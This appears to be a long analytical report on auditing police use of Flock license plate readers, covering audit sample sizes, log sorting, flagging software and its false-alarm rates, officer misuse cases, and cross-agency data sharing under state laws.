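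In Chandler, Arizona, a routine audit found, for the first time in three years, an anomaly that normal police work couldn't explain, according to City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). The same announcement ended the city's use of 40 Flock cameras. Chandler's officers may have behaved well during those three years, or the audits may have checked too few searches to catch misuse. The arithmetic below suggests that the second explanation is plausible wherever the samples are small.

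### How many searches to check

Suppose a department's officers run 5,000 searches in a quarter and 28 of those searches are improper, all by one officer looking for one car. A reviewer draws 15 searches at random. The chance that the first is proper is 4,972 in 5,000, the chance that the next is also proper is 4,971 in 4,999, and so on. Multiplying the 15 fractions gives about 0.92, the chance that all 15 are proper. The sample therefore has only about an 8 percent chance of including any of the 28 improper searches.

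Larger samples do better, but slowly. The last column assumes that it takes three minutes to compare a search with its case file.

| Searches checked | Chance of including at least one of the 28 | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | 45 minutes |
| 50 | 25% | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 43% | 5 hours |
| 250 | 76% | 12.5 hours |
| 506 | 95% | 25 hours |

If the officer kept making improper searches at the same rate, even four audits of 15 searches each would together have only about a 29 percent chance of including at least one.

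These figures are also too optimistic, because they assume that the reviewer recognizes every improper search in the sample. The sample of 506 would contain about three of the 28 improper searches on average, each with a plausible offense type. If the reviewer recognized half of the improper searches in the sample, the chance of catching the officer would fall from 95 percent to about 77 percent. A reviewer who checks only whether the fields are filled in would recognize almost none, and could check all 5,000 searches without finding anything.

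Choosing the same number of searches from each user works better than a simple random sample against officers who rarely use the system for real work. Suppose the department has 100 users and the officer ran only 35 searches in the quarter, 28 of them improper. Checking two searches from every user takes 200 checks and has about a 96 percent chance of including an improper one, compared with 68 percent for a simple random sample of 200. The advantage shrinks if the officer is a busy detective whose improper searches are a small part of the detective's total.

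### Sorting by officer and plate

There is a much cheaper way to find the 28 searches. A supervisor can do what reporters have done with released logs, and count how often each user searched for each car. This takes a few minutes however long the log is. With the highest counts first, the invented department's list might begin like this:

| User | Car | Searches | Over how many days | Offense types given |
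|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 522 | Car A | 28 | 10 | Burglary, fraud, theft, assault, drugs |
| Detective 208 | Car B | 11 | 6 | Homicide |
| Officer 417 | Car C | 4 | 2 | Burglary |

The supervisor would notice Officer 522 immediately and could start by checking Car A's registration. Detective 208 is probably looking for a homicide suspect, and a quick look at the case file should show whether that is right.

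Residents of Joplin, Missouri, did roughly this with their police department's records. The group that counted one-word reasons there also found that one user had made 25 percent of the department's searches between January 1 and October 12, 2025. That user had searched for two plates a combined 542 times, nearly twice a day, often late at night. *Police investigation finds Joplin officer improperly used surveillance tool* reports that the group published its findings one day before the city's announcement. A member of the group said they had known there was a problem by October. The residents had no access to case files and could not question anyone, so a supervisor who did the same count should have been able to settle the matter far sooner.

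Sorting the log will not pick out an officer who looked up one plate once as a favor to a friend. It also doesn't show why a search happened, so the supervisor still has to compare the top entries with their cases. A sensible monthly audit would sort the whole log, check the highest counts, and then check a random sample of the rest. Software that flags unusual searches can do the sorting continuously, but a department can get most of the benefit without buying it.

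Some questions can be answered only by checking the whole log. In May 2026, a local newsroom asked the police chief of Redwood City, California, about several searches that seemed improper. The Almanac (2026) reports that the chief defended each one and said the next day that the city had seen no evidence of unauthorized agencies using its data. The chief then ordered a review of the full log, and staff built their own tool to examine 10,192,450 records. They found 99 unauthorized queries, most of which happened because Flock had wrongly classified other agencies as California law enforcement. The chief admitted that checking only the department's own settings had been the "wrong approach".

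A random sample would have needed about 300,000 records for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those 99. The department could check every record because it only had to determine whether each agency was allowed to search there. *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) describes San Francisco's 2026 audit, which dealt with the same kind of question. A tool can't as easily determine whether a Redwood City officer had a good reason to look for a particular car.

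### What audit laws ask for

By one 2026 count, 13 states require audits of plate readers. Minnesota has one of the more demanding laws on paper. It requires an independent audit every two years to determine, among other things, "how the data are used" and whether the agency destroys them on time. Two recent Minnesota audits show how much discretion the law leaves.

The St. Paul police department asked LOGIS (Local Government Information Systems) to audit its license-plate reader program. LOGIS's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Biennial Audit* (2025) lists the tests behind each of its seven findings. The auditors read the department's policy, interviewed staff, and looked at screenshots supplied by the police, including one showing that the system requires a reason and a case number. To check the log of use, they read the relevant part of the policy and received the latest public log.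 They found no exceptions under any heading. None of the listed tests compared a search with a case file, so the audit could have found no exceptions even if an officer had used the system to track his ex-wife for the whole two years.

For the *Minneapolis Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Program Report* (2026), the City Auditor's Office got direct access to the plate-reader system, so its auditors didn't have to rely on what the police chose to show them. They also set out to evaluate whether staff were following the department's procedures. They concluded that the department complied with the law, and noted that it limited access to staff with investigative or analytical jobs and confirmed their training before granting it.

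The auditors made two recommendations, both about management. They wanted the department to review independent reports on its vendor's security, and to write down and formally approve its procedures for granting and removing access and for checking that old data has been deleted. Both are sensible, and missing paperwork of this kind has let former employees elsewhere keep their accounts. But the report doesn't give the number of searches the auditors tested or describe what they compared them with. It came out in February 2026 and covered 2023 and 2024, so the oldest searches were already three years old. An audit on that schedule can show whether a program follows the law, but it comes too late to protect someone an officer is following now.

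In California, the pressure has come from a civil grand jury, a panel of 19 citizens that investigates local government. *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, 2026) examined whether police in the county, which has more than 500 plate readers, were following state law and their own policies. *Grand jury finds many police agencies aren’t following their own policies* (Cartwright, 2026) quotes the jury's finding that the audit materials were "inconsistent in scope and rigor", but the jury also praised Atherton, Belmont, Pacifica and Woodside for strong transparency and audit practices.

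This is a clear improvement on 2020, when the state auditor found no audits of searches. The remaining inconsistency is partly due to laws that require an audit without defining one. A state could fix much of this by requiring agencies to sort the full log by user and plate every month, compare a minimum number of searches with their case files, and publish how many they checked and how many failed. The minimum should rise with the number of searches, since checking 15 would be a serious check for a village that runs 60 a quarter but close to useless for a city that runs 5,000.

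## Software that flags unusual searches

A supervisor who sorts the search log every month can find a heavy misuser within weeks. Flagging software does much the same sorting continuously, so nobody has to remember to check. Officials in Georgia and Kentucky credit Flock's software with uncovering misuse in the summer of 2026. But no independent evaluator has measured how many cases it misses, and on plausible assumptions most of the officers it flags will have done nothing wrong.

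### How the software picks out a search

Software needs a baseline to identify unusual searches. Flock's Audit Assistance tool looks for patterns outside an agency's typical usage, according to the company's launch announcement in Police Magazine, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). The tool shows these patterns to the agency's administrators or commanders, who decide whether to look further.

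Flock won't disclose its exact criteria, arguing that doing so would help misusers avoid detection. That is a fair worry, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the criteria are any good. The general signs are public, though each also has innocent explanations. The Washington Post lists repeated searches for one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers, The Philadelphia Inquirer adds bursts of searches in the middle of the night, and Kantra mentions one plate searched under several case numbers.

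| Sign | Possible misuse | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many searches for one plate | Following a partner or former partner | Looking for a fugitive, or a quirk of the software |
| Bursts at night | Checking where someone is sleeping | A night shift |
| Searches off the clock | Private use from home | Overtime, or an urgent call to a detective |
| One plate, several case numbers | Borrowing real cases as cover | One car used in a string of burglaries |

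Repeated searches for one plate can be a stronger sign of misuse than searches at unusual hours. In the released logs that van Pelt analyzed, the Braselton chief searched for one plate 411 times, and about 20 percent of those searches fell outside his usual hours of noon to midnight. A rule based only on the time of day would have missed the other 80 percent, but counting the searches for each plate would have been enough to flag the pattern.

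Whether an officer's searches look unusual also depends on what the software compares them with. A homicide detective will look unusual next to the whole department simply for searching a lot, while an officer who has tracked his wife for two years will look normal if he is compared only with his own past. Flock's announcement refers to the agency's typical usage, which avoids the second problem in a large department. In a department of ten, however, one heavy misuser can account for much of that typical usage.

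### From an option to a requirement

Flock made Audit Assistance generally available on April 16, 2026, after testing it with agencies that included the Fairfax County police in Virginia. The tool, meant to catch misuse, was free, but agencies had to opt in. On August 13, Langley wrote that more than a third of customers had done so. Flock has about 7,000 law-enforcement customers, so more than 4,000 agencies had not turned it on after four months. Flock doesn't seem to have published a newer figure.

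Langley announced at the same time that all law-enforcement customers would have to adopt the tool by the end of 2026. The agencies that volunteered are probably better supervised than the rest, so the remaining departments may have more misuse to find and fewer people ready to investigate it. Flock can't make departments read the alerts, and Security Management points out that the new features work only if customers set up their own review process.

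Flock told WKBW that the automatic lockouts it announced on the same day are meant to take effect before misuse becomes "recurring or widespread". Langley gave no date for them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company was still considering them.

Like the case-number rule, this requirement doesn't cover departments that use other vendors. Leonardo, one of those vendors, has argued that every action in a plate-reader system should go into a tamper-proof audit trail, according to a summary in Police Magazine. That would give supervisors a log to read, but not necessarily alerts about unusual searches. Flock calls its compliance products the first of their kind, which is a sales claim. A department that uses Motorola, Axon or Leonardo should ask the vendor whether it offers automated flagging, and can sort an exported log itself in the meantime.

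### The Georgia cases

By August 2026, Georgia agencies had fired, suspended or charged dozens of officers over plate searches, mostly within a few months. Abusaid (2026) writes in *Amid growing scrutiny, Atlanta police look to root out Flock misuse* that the new flagging software seems to have caused this surge in discipline and charges. The timing is consistent with this, but the agencies' accounts are less definite.

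Croft reported several of the cases below. The Albany details come from the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026), the Savannah details from the Savannah Police Department, and the Gwinnett County details from FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*.

| Agency | What happened | What uncovered the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah police | Fired six employees | The department's own auditing, including Audit Assistance |
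| Bibb County sheriff | Accused deputies of misuse | Audit Assistance, according to the sheriff |
| Albany police | Five officers arrested and no longer employed there | An internal audit; tool not named |
| DeKalb County police | Suspended eight employees; none fired or charged when Croft reported it | An audit; tool not named |
| Conyers police | Dispatch supervisor arrested | An audit; tool not named |
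| Richmond County sheriff | Three deputies fired and arrested | An investigation; tool not named |
| Gwinnett County police | Fired three officers | An internal audit in one case, before the department had the tool; role of the tool unclear in the other two |

Only Savannah and Bibb County credit Audit Assistance by name. DeKalb County says it audits its system regularly, so it may have found the violations without the software. Langley wrote only that reviews prompted by the tool had been "associated with" the arrests of several officers.

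Georgia had other reasons for a wave of cases. It is one of a handful of states that make it a crime to use plate data without a legitimate police purpose, so a search that might lead to a reprimand elsewhere can lead to an arrest and a press release. Georgia law doesn't require departments to audit their systems, but each firing gave neighboring chiefs a reason to check. A department's first thorough check can turn up misuse from months or years earlier, so the number of cases could jump in 2026 even if misuse had not increased.

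The Savannah case best shows how the tool fits into an investigation. The department had access to the tool from April and opened an internal investigation on July 27, after finding searches that seemed to have no police purpose. The searches involved acquaintances and family members, and one officer had given people from another agency access to the department's system. Savannah fired four officers and two civilian employees and asked state investigators to look at all six cases. State agents arrested four former Savannah employees in August.

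Savannah's mayor said "the safeguards worked". They did find the misuse, but the police department didn't open an investigation until more than three months after the tool became available. It isn't clear whether the department turned the tool on late, received the alerts late or was slow to act on them. The department now runs weekly audits, which suggests it didn't think the software was enough by itself.

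Gwinnett County found a case of misuse before it got Flock's expanded auditing in June. Police had arrested an officer in May after an internal audit found that she had used law-enforcement databases to monitor a former partner. In September, prosecutors charged two more officers with misusing plate data. The police department fired all three on the same day.

After an audit led to the firing of his deputies, a Georgia sheriff said that law enforcement had failed as a profession and that Flock had "failed from the beginning", according to CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*. His complaint about Flock has some merit, since counting repeated searches is simple and the company sold the system for years before offering a tool to do it.

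### The Shively officer

The strongest case for automated flagging comes from Shively, Kentucky. Morales, in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, reports that a patrol officer allegedly ran 2,048 searches, about 16 a day, between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to his child's mother. The officer gave a drug investigation as the reason, but officials say nobody was investigating her and she has no history of drug offenses.

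Audit Assistance flagged the searches on a Monday in late August, and the officer was in custody by Tuesday. He faces criminal charges and is suspended without pay. His stated reason would have passed almost any check of the form, because narcotics investigations do involve repeated searches for one car, but it did not match the department's actual cases when someone compared them.

But the alert came more than three months after the last of these searches. Police say 241 of them took place between April 17 and May 6, while the woman had a protective order in force. Flock had released the tool on April 16. If Shively had turned it on that day and acted on the first alert, it might have prevented most of those 241 searches. It isn't clear when the department turned it on, but the late alert suggests that the software can examine old searches as well as new ones.

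A lockout that suspended the account after 100 searches for the same woman's vehicles would have blocked about 95 percent of the searches. Very few legitimate investigations would need that many without a supervisor knowing.

### Atlanta's 79 searches

Atlanta's police department is the largest in Georgia, and its union president says every officer has access to Flock. In August 2026 the mayor ordered a review of how the department used the system. Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reported in September that the city had flagged about 79 of the 115,578 searches made so far that year, or 0.07 percent, for further investigation. The chief expected to finish the investigation within 60 days.

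On November 18 the department announced that it had completed its review, but the 79 searches were still under investigation and it had announced no outcome for any of them. 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reports that the department expected to finish within 60 days, or by mid-January 2027. Some of the searches could be a year old by the time the public learns what they were for.

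The department also said that the other 99.93 percent of searches were within policy and training, which is a much stronger claim than its evidence supports. Comparing 115,578 searches with their case files at three minutes each would take about 5,800 hours, or roughly 35 people working full time for a month. The review took about a month, and the department hasn't described an effort on that scale. It almost certainly screened the searches more quickly, so "within policy" probably means nothing about them stood out.

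The Hall County review marked about 11 percent of the searches it covered for scrutiny. At that rate, Atlanta would have had about 13,000 searches to examine instead of 79. Atlanta's officers may well have searched more carefully, and Hall County may have chosen to review searches that already looked suspicious. But a difference that large probably has more to do with how the two reviews were done than with how the officers searched.

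Counting searches is also a poor way to measure misuse. The 79 searches could come from one officer following one person or from 79 officers who each made a typing error, which would call for very different responses. Atlanta should publish the number of officers and plates involved, along with the outcomes.

### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Suppose 100,000 people have accounts, 1 in 1,000 of them misuses the system, and the software flags 90 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Flock has published no error rates, so these are assumptions, but a tool with these error rates would be fairly good.

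1. There are 100 misusers. The software flags 90 and misses 10.
2. The other 99,900 users are innocent. The software flags 1 percent of them, or 999.
3. It has flagged 1,089 people in all. Only 90 of them, about 8 percent, are misusers.

The software wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent users, but 11 out of 12 flagged users are innocent because innocent users far outnumber misusers. Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

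| Assumptions | Misusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Catches only 50% of misusers | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| Catches every misuser | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 user in 100 is a misuser | 900 | 990 | 48% |

Catching every misuser would barely make a flag more reliable. Flagging a tenth as many innocent officers would make it almost six times as reliable, but a vendor that made its tool strict enough to do this would normally miss more misusers.

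The true rate of misuse is unknown. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System* (2026) calls publicly reported misuse rare. The Washington Post's first count of at least 50 officers would be about 1 in 2,800 of Flock's active users, but it includes only officers who were caught, and some of them used other companies' readers. Savannah's six would fit a rate of 1 in 1,000 only if the department had 6,000 users, which is implausible for a city of its size. But Savannah is in the news because it found misuse, so it may not be typical. A rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 seems a reasonable guess for departments that have never checked.

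In McDonough, Georgia, Flock's software flagged 32 searches between January and July 2026, and the police department judged all of them legitimate, according to WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026). *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals* (Lupiani, 2026) reports that the department added weekly reviews but didn't explain why the software had flagged those searches. An honest department would be expected to find only false alarms, but a lenient reviewer would report the same result, and outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing why the searches were flagged.

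### What the reviewer has to do

At the assumed rates, the software would flag about 1,500 of Flock's 140,000 users, or roughly one for every five of the 7,000 agencies. Even if the 1 percent error rate applied afresh each month, the average agency would get only two or three false alarms a year. A department with 2,000 users would get about 20 a month, enough to take real work but still manageable.

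The harder problem is that reviewers will get used to innocent explanations. If 8 percent of flagged users are misusers, a supervisor who looks into ten flagged users has about a 42 percent chance of finding no misuse. After a year of clearing colleagues, it's easy to clear the next one with a quick glance at the reason field, which in Shively listed a drug investigation.

The reviewer should compare a flagged search with its case as fully as in a hand audit, and should record the officer's explanation and the evidence for it so that someone else can later check a few of the cleared cases. Savannah assigned its weekly audits to its Office of Professional Standards, which is a better choice than the officer's own sergeant.

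Flagged officers need protection too. Abusaid reports that Atlanta's union president and a lawyer who defends Georgia officers worry that a typing error could get someone flagged. An officer can easily explain a mistyped plate if the reviewer asks about it privately, but will have a much harder time clearing their name once the department has announced an investigation. Departments should respond to a flag by opening the case file, and should not treat it as an accusation unless the records contradict each other.

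A false alarm does more harm when it locks the user out. With the rates above, about 920 of every 1,000 locked-out users would be innocent, and some would be in the middle of urgent work. Flock could reduce that harm by locking accounts only for extreme patterns and sending milder ones to a reviewer. Someone also has to be available to restore access at 3 a.m., and in a small town that person may be the police chief.

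A chief who administers the system can review his own alerts and might be able to lift his own suspension. The Braselton chief's former girlfriend told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she worried the changes were a "temporary Band-Aid". Langley hopes mayors and city managers will push for regular audits or for supervision by an outside police force. Flock could instead build the software to send every alert about a chief or administrator to someone outside the department, which would be more dependable.

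### What flagging can miss

The ACLU (2026) objects that arrests don't measure how well the tool works. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether Flock is catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. This is right, and it applies to low numbers as well as high ones. A department might flag five people because it has five misusers and an excellent tool, or because it has 100 misusers and a poor one.

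The Sarasota police had been using Audit Assistance since the spring, but they learned of hundreds of searches for one vehicle only when a reporter emailed them. The tool may have missed this obvious pattern, the searches may have predated the tool, or an alert may have gone unread. In any of these cases, a department would have no flags to report despite a serious case in its log.

Like a sorted log, any such software has trouble catching an officer who looks up a plate once as a favor, or an improper search among hundreds of proper ones. If a whole department shares a bad habit, such as running searches that its own policy forbids, a tool that looks for departures from typical usage may not flag it. Flock's announcement describes its tool in terms of search patterns, so the tool may not cover hot-list entries, and it can't check searches in another vendor's system.

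The software also has little information about officers' private lives. Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that reviewers should pay special attention to plates tied to spouses, former partners, relatives and acquaintances. A department could compare searched plates with cars registered at its officers' addresses. This would find some spouses but not a former girlfriend who has moved away, and she may be the person most at risk.

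### Testing the tool

Isaacs, of the Policing Project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that departments shouldn't let the tool replace human audits until there is evidence that it does what Flock says. Flock could get that evidence without publishing its criteria. It could give an independent evaluator the logs from cases that victims, reporters and supervisors uncovered without the tool, and let the evaluator count how many the software flags. Cases the tool found would not help, because it would flag all of them.

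Testing the tool on old misuse cases would tend to make it look good, since those cases are mostly blatant. An evaluator could add less obvious simulated searches, using the plates of patrol cars so that nobody's movements are exposed. False alarms are simpler to measure. Flock would need to collect the outcome of every review from its customers and publish how many flagged users the agencies cleared.

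Departments can also check for themselves what the software misses. Each month, a reviewer could pick a few unflagged users at random and compare their searches with case files. If Atlanta checked 300 unflagged searches this way and found no problems, it could say with reasonable confidence that fewer than about 1 percent were improper. That claim is much weaker than the 99.93 percent figure, but the department would have evidence for it.

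## Searches by and for other agencies

A police department can retrain, suspend or fire its own officers, but not the outsiders who search its camera data. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits, software that looks for anomalies and a public transparency portal. According to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), an article on DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, these safeguards do not cover the thousands of outside agencies that query the town's data.

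Network sharing makes every control harder to apply because the officer who runs a search answers to one agency, the data belongs to another, and the two may be under different laws. The agency that owns the data can see that a search took place but can't read the case file to check the reason for it. The officer's supervisor has access to the file but little reason to ask whether the search broke another state's law.

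### How agencies share their data

Flock Safety's software lets an agency's administrator choose who else may search the agency's data. In June 2025, Flock said administrators could share with one department at a time, with every agency within a set distance, with the whole state, or through National Lookup. National Lookup lets police search for one complete plate number across every agency that has joined. According to the ACLU, Flock told Senator Wyden that 75 percent of its police customers had joined.

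Some agencies have shared data without meaning to. Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that broad sharing is the default on some platforms, and described a chief who said he hadn't known his department was in the nationwide lookup. Mountain View, California, says Flock turned on a nationwide setting without the police department's knowledge. Several federal agencies then searched one of the city's cameras between August and November 2024, according to ABC7 News' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data*.

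The police in Round Rock, Texas, deliberately share data from their 43 license-plate readers with 1,453 agencies, more than half of them outside Texas. KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the department approves each agency but has no written agreement with some of them. Atstupenas warns that the weakest policy in a wide network effectively governs all of its data.

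### The Texas abortion search

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* reported later that month that the search had covered more than 83,000 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The EFF found that the sergeant had searched twice, first through a week of data from 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks (a network is one customer's cameras), and then through a month of data from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks.

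The sheriff said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death. Flock said deputies were looking for a missing person and had never investigated her criminally. The incident report and the lead detective's sworn affidavit, which EFF obtained later, describe a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman's partner had reported the abortion to deputies about two weeks after it happened. Deputies asked prosecutors whether they could charge her and learned that Texas law didn't allow it. When she came to the sheriff's office a week later, they questioned her about the abortion and read her text messages. They learned only then that she wanted to report her partner for choking her and putting a gun to her head. Prosecutors later charged him over the assault.

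The sergeant's report supports the sheriff. He wrote that officers at the house had mentioned a large amount of blood and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. But he wrote this on June 5, after the search had become a national story, and the detective did not mention blood in the affidavit. The sergeant may have been worried about her while his colleagues investigated her, but the records contradict the claim that she was never under investigation. When he typed the reason for the search, he mentioned the abortion and not her safety.

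The wider search left an entry in thousands of agencies' logs. If one person in each of the 6,809 networks had spent a minute reading that entry, they would together have spent about 113 hours on a single search. None of them could have opened the case file, which was in Johnson County. They could have phoned the sheriff's office to ask about the word "abortion", but Flock has since removed typed reasons from outside-search logs, so they would no longer see it.

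Both searches also listed the real case number of the death investigation. Neither a mandatory case number nor a supervisor in Johnson County who compared the searches with the file would have stopped them, because they concerned the right case and the right woman. Case numbers and audits are good at exposing officers who deceive their own department, but they do little when the department approves of the search and the objection comes from the state where the cameras are.

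### Searching on behalf of immigration agents

According to Security Management, 404 Media reported in May 2025 that federal immigration agents were getting Flock data by asking local police for it. Reporters then found thousands of searches in local logs with reasons such as "ICE", "immigration" and "deportee", according to the ACLU. Some states allow local police to help enforce immigration law and others forbid it, so a search may be legal in the officer's own state even if it reaches cameras in a state where it is illegal.

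Federal agencies also had direct access. According to recommendations from Berkeley's police oversight board (City of Berkeley, 2026), an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found in August 2025 that Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois data through National Lookup. That month, Flock Safety (2025) said it would no longer add federal users to statewide or nationwide lookup and promised to correct the public record where it had "inadvertently provided incomplete information". Flock Safety says that agencies have been able to turn off all federal sharing with one switch since January 2026.

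The switch blocks federal agencies from searching the data directly. It can't stop a local officer from running a plate for a federal agent, because that search comes from an ordinary local account.

### State limits and the San Francisco audit

California, which has some of the strictest rules, bars its police from sharing plate data with any out-of-state or federal agency. According to an email from Flock Safety, the company disabled National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025 and blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up sharing with them in June. It acknowledged that some California communities had shared data out of state before then. The state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 over sharing with federal agencies, according to the City of Berkeley. As in Illinois, the legal trouble fell on the supplier of the data rather than the people who searched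 it.

In May 2026, San Francisco police discovered an unplanned way around these blocks when they found 299 improper searches, made over about a year, in a routine audit of their Flock network. The searches came through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among police agencies. Mission Local (2026) reports that the center had given night-time access to the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento whose analysts ran searches for outside agencies. These included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service, the US Marshals, and the state police of Idaho and Oregon. The analysts reportedly didn't know that California law forbade these searches.

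KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that Flock's spokesperson said the audit logs had enabled the police to find the problem and that this was how accountability should work. That is fair for San Francisco, where the department found the 299 searches even though they were only about 0.005 percent of the total, which implies roughly six million searches in a year. But each request also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, so the 299 searches must have left at least 158,000 entries in those agencies' logs, and San Francisco's police say they were the first to notice what appears to be a statewide problem.

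The police chief cut off the center's access and started an internal review. Many of the listed searches were for serious investigations, such as homicide and kidnapping, while others were for theft and poaching. The department says that neither Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) nor the Department of Homeland Security was among the requesters. The IRS was a requester, and it had agreed in 2025 to share data with ICE. There is no evidence that the IRS passed on San Francisco's plate data, but the search log wouldn't record it if it had.

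A ban on outside accounts therefore needs both a rule about searches on behalf of outsiders and a log field that records who asked. An analyst who had to enter "Idaho State Police" might realize that the search was illegal, and a reviewer could find all such searches by sorting the log by that field.

### The settings in Pflugerville

Pflugerville, Texas, had 28 cameras under its Flock contract and a policy of sharing only with approved partners, which it thought had prevented these problems. Search records obtained by a resident showed that 459 outside organizations had run nearly 1.6 million searches covering its cameras in six months. The city had authorized 83 organizations, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*. FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* reports that the city's page on Flock's website listed only 78, all in Texas.

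A council member said that staff had investigated and found the settings correct, with statewide and national sharing blocked, but he wrote that "the system appears to be doing something else." The city was considering suing Flock, so its account may be incomplete. Out-of-state agencies made at least 865 of the searches, a tiny fraction, which suggests that most of the unauthorized access came from other Texas police.

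The Pflugerville City Council voted unanimously in August 2026 to end the contract. In October it passed new rules on AI, surveillance tools and data sharing (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*).

Nobody in Pflugerville could have checked the purpose of those searches, which came to about 8,800 a day. At three minutes each, comparing them all with their case files would have taken 80,000 hours, or about 80 people working full time for the six months, even if every outside agency had opened its files. But a clerk could easily have found the unauthorized agencies by comparing the agency names in the outside-search log with the 83 on the approved list. Flock still includes agency names in that log, so any department can do this every month, and it is a much better check than reading the settings page.

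### Blocking searches by their stated reason

An Illinois law that took effect in 2024 bars out-of-state police from searching the state's plate data for immigration offenses, abortion or gender-affirming care. Flock Safety first asked outside agencies to attest in the software that they would comply. After finding that some still entered prohibited reasons, it introduced a keyword filter in June 2025, a month after the Texas search. If a typed reason contains a listed term, the software leaves out every network that has the filter on and searches the rest. Flock now offers the filter to police customers nationwide.

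The ACLU objects that the block works only if officers enter their real reason for a search, since a vague reason gets through. Senator Wyden got Flock to agree in July 2025 to filter searches of Oregon data, but by October he was calling the agreement "meaningless" because the filters were easy to get around.

The argument for the block is that many officers entered their real reasons for searching. Thousands of entries named immigration, some from users who had already attested to the Illinois rules, which suggests that many didn't know or didn't care that the search was illegal elsewhere. A filter would have dropped Illinois from each of those searches and from the abortion search. The San Francisco analysts also seem not to have known the law, but a filter for immigration and abortion terms wouldn't have affected their searches.

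The ACLU's objection gets stronger as officers learn which words cause trouble. The ACLU quotes a text message from an officer on a task force with federal agents. The officer had lost access to Flock and thought that someone using another member's account might have typed "immigration", drawing "undue attention". Where the text box is optional, officers can also leave it empty, which gives a keyword filter little to check.

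It is also hard to tell from the logs whether the block works. If entries containing "immigration" disappeared after June 2025, officers might have stopped running the searches or just stopped describing them that way. Flock overlooked this kind of problem after the Texas case, when it said that an audit of all searches had found no credible case of police using the system to locate vulnerable women seeking healthcare. The ACLU points out that such an audit could find only officers who had stated that purpose. A real test would compare samples of searches from before and after the block with the case files at the agencies that ran them.

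Flock's newer control, which Langley announced in August 2026, lets cities choose which offenses other agencies may search their cameras for. His example is a city that allows searches for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime but blocks immigration enforcement. That city would probably still have allowed the Texas search. The sheriff described it as a search for a missing person, and his deputies' paperwork called it a death investigation, so either label could have fit a permitted category. The filter should be better at blocking searches for minor matters such as noise complaints, since officers have less reason to lie about those.

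### Four ways to share

An agency can keep its data to itself, answer requests one at a time, give access to named partners or join the nationwide lookup. Wider sharing helps outside investigators more and leaves the agency less able to check what they do.

| Choice | Who runs the search | What the data's owner can check | What investigators give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | The owner's staff, for their own cases | The search and the case | Neighbors get no help from these cameras |
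| Case-by-case requests | The owner's staff, when another agency asks | The request and its explanation, before the search | Time, and the chance to find a car without knowing where to ask |
| Named partners | Partner agencies' officers | The log, and case files if the agreement requires partners to show them | Past sightings outside the group |
| Nationwide | Officers at thousands of agencies | A log entry without the plate or the officer's name | Nothing directly, unless residents force the cameras out |

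Police have good evidence that sharing license-plate data solves cases. Austin no longer had Flock cameras when three suspects allegedly went on a shooting spree there in 2026, but cameras in neighboring Manor helped find the suspects, KUT News reports. Rankin and Lauer mention the use of Flock's cameras in the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Flock has also published a searchable collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its technology, according to *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026).

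The choice between nationwide and narrower access depends on how many of those cases would have failed without nationwide access. Manor is next to Austin, so a named-partner agreement or a phone call would have been enough. Flock could settle much of this by reporting how many of the 3,000 cases depended on a camera in another state. Without that count, the collection supports the use of plate readers and some sharing, but it is only weak evidence for National Lookup.

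Hot lists also reduce what an agency loses by leaving the nationwide lookup. A kidnapper's plate in the FBI's database can still trigger alerts across the country without anyone searching another agency's past sightings. The agency mostly loses help in reconstructing where a car has already been. This can matter a lot in a trafficking case that crosses several states, where detectives may not know which departments to call.

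Case-by-case sharing is the only arrangement in which someone at the agency that owns the data learns the reason for a search before an outsider gets a result. The Texas state police share some Flock data with Austin this way in joint investigations. Handling each request takes staff time, and a small department may have nobody to answer overnight, so case-by-case sharing would suit rare requests from distant agencies better than daily requests from neighboring ones.

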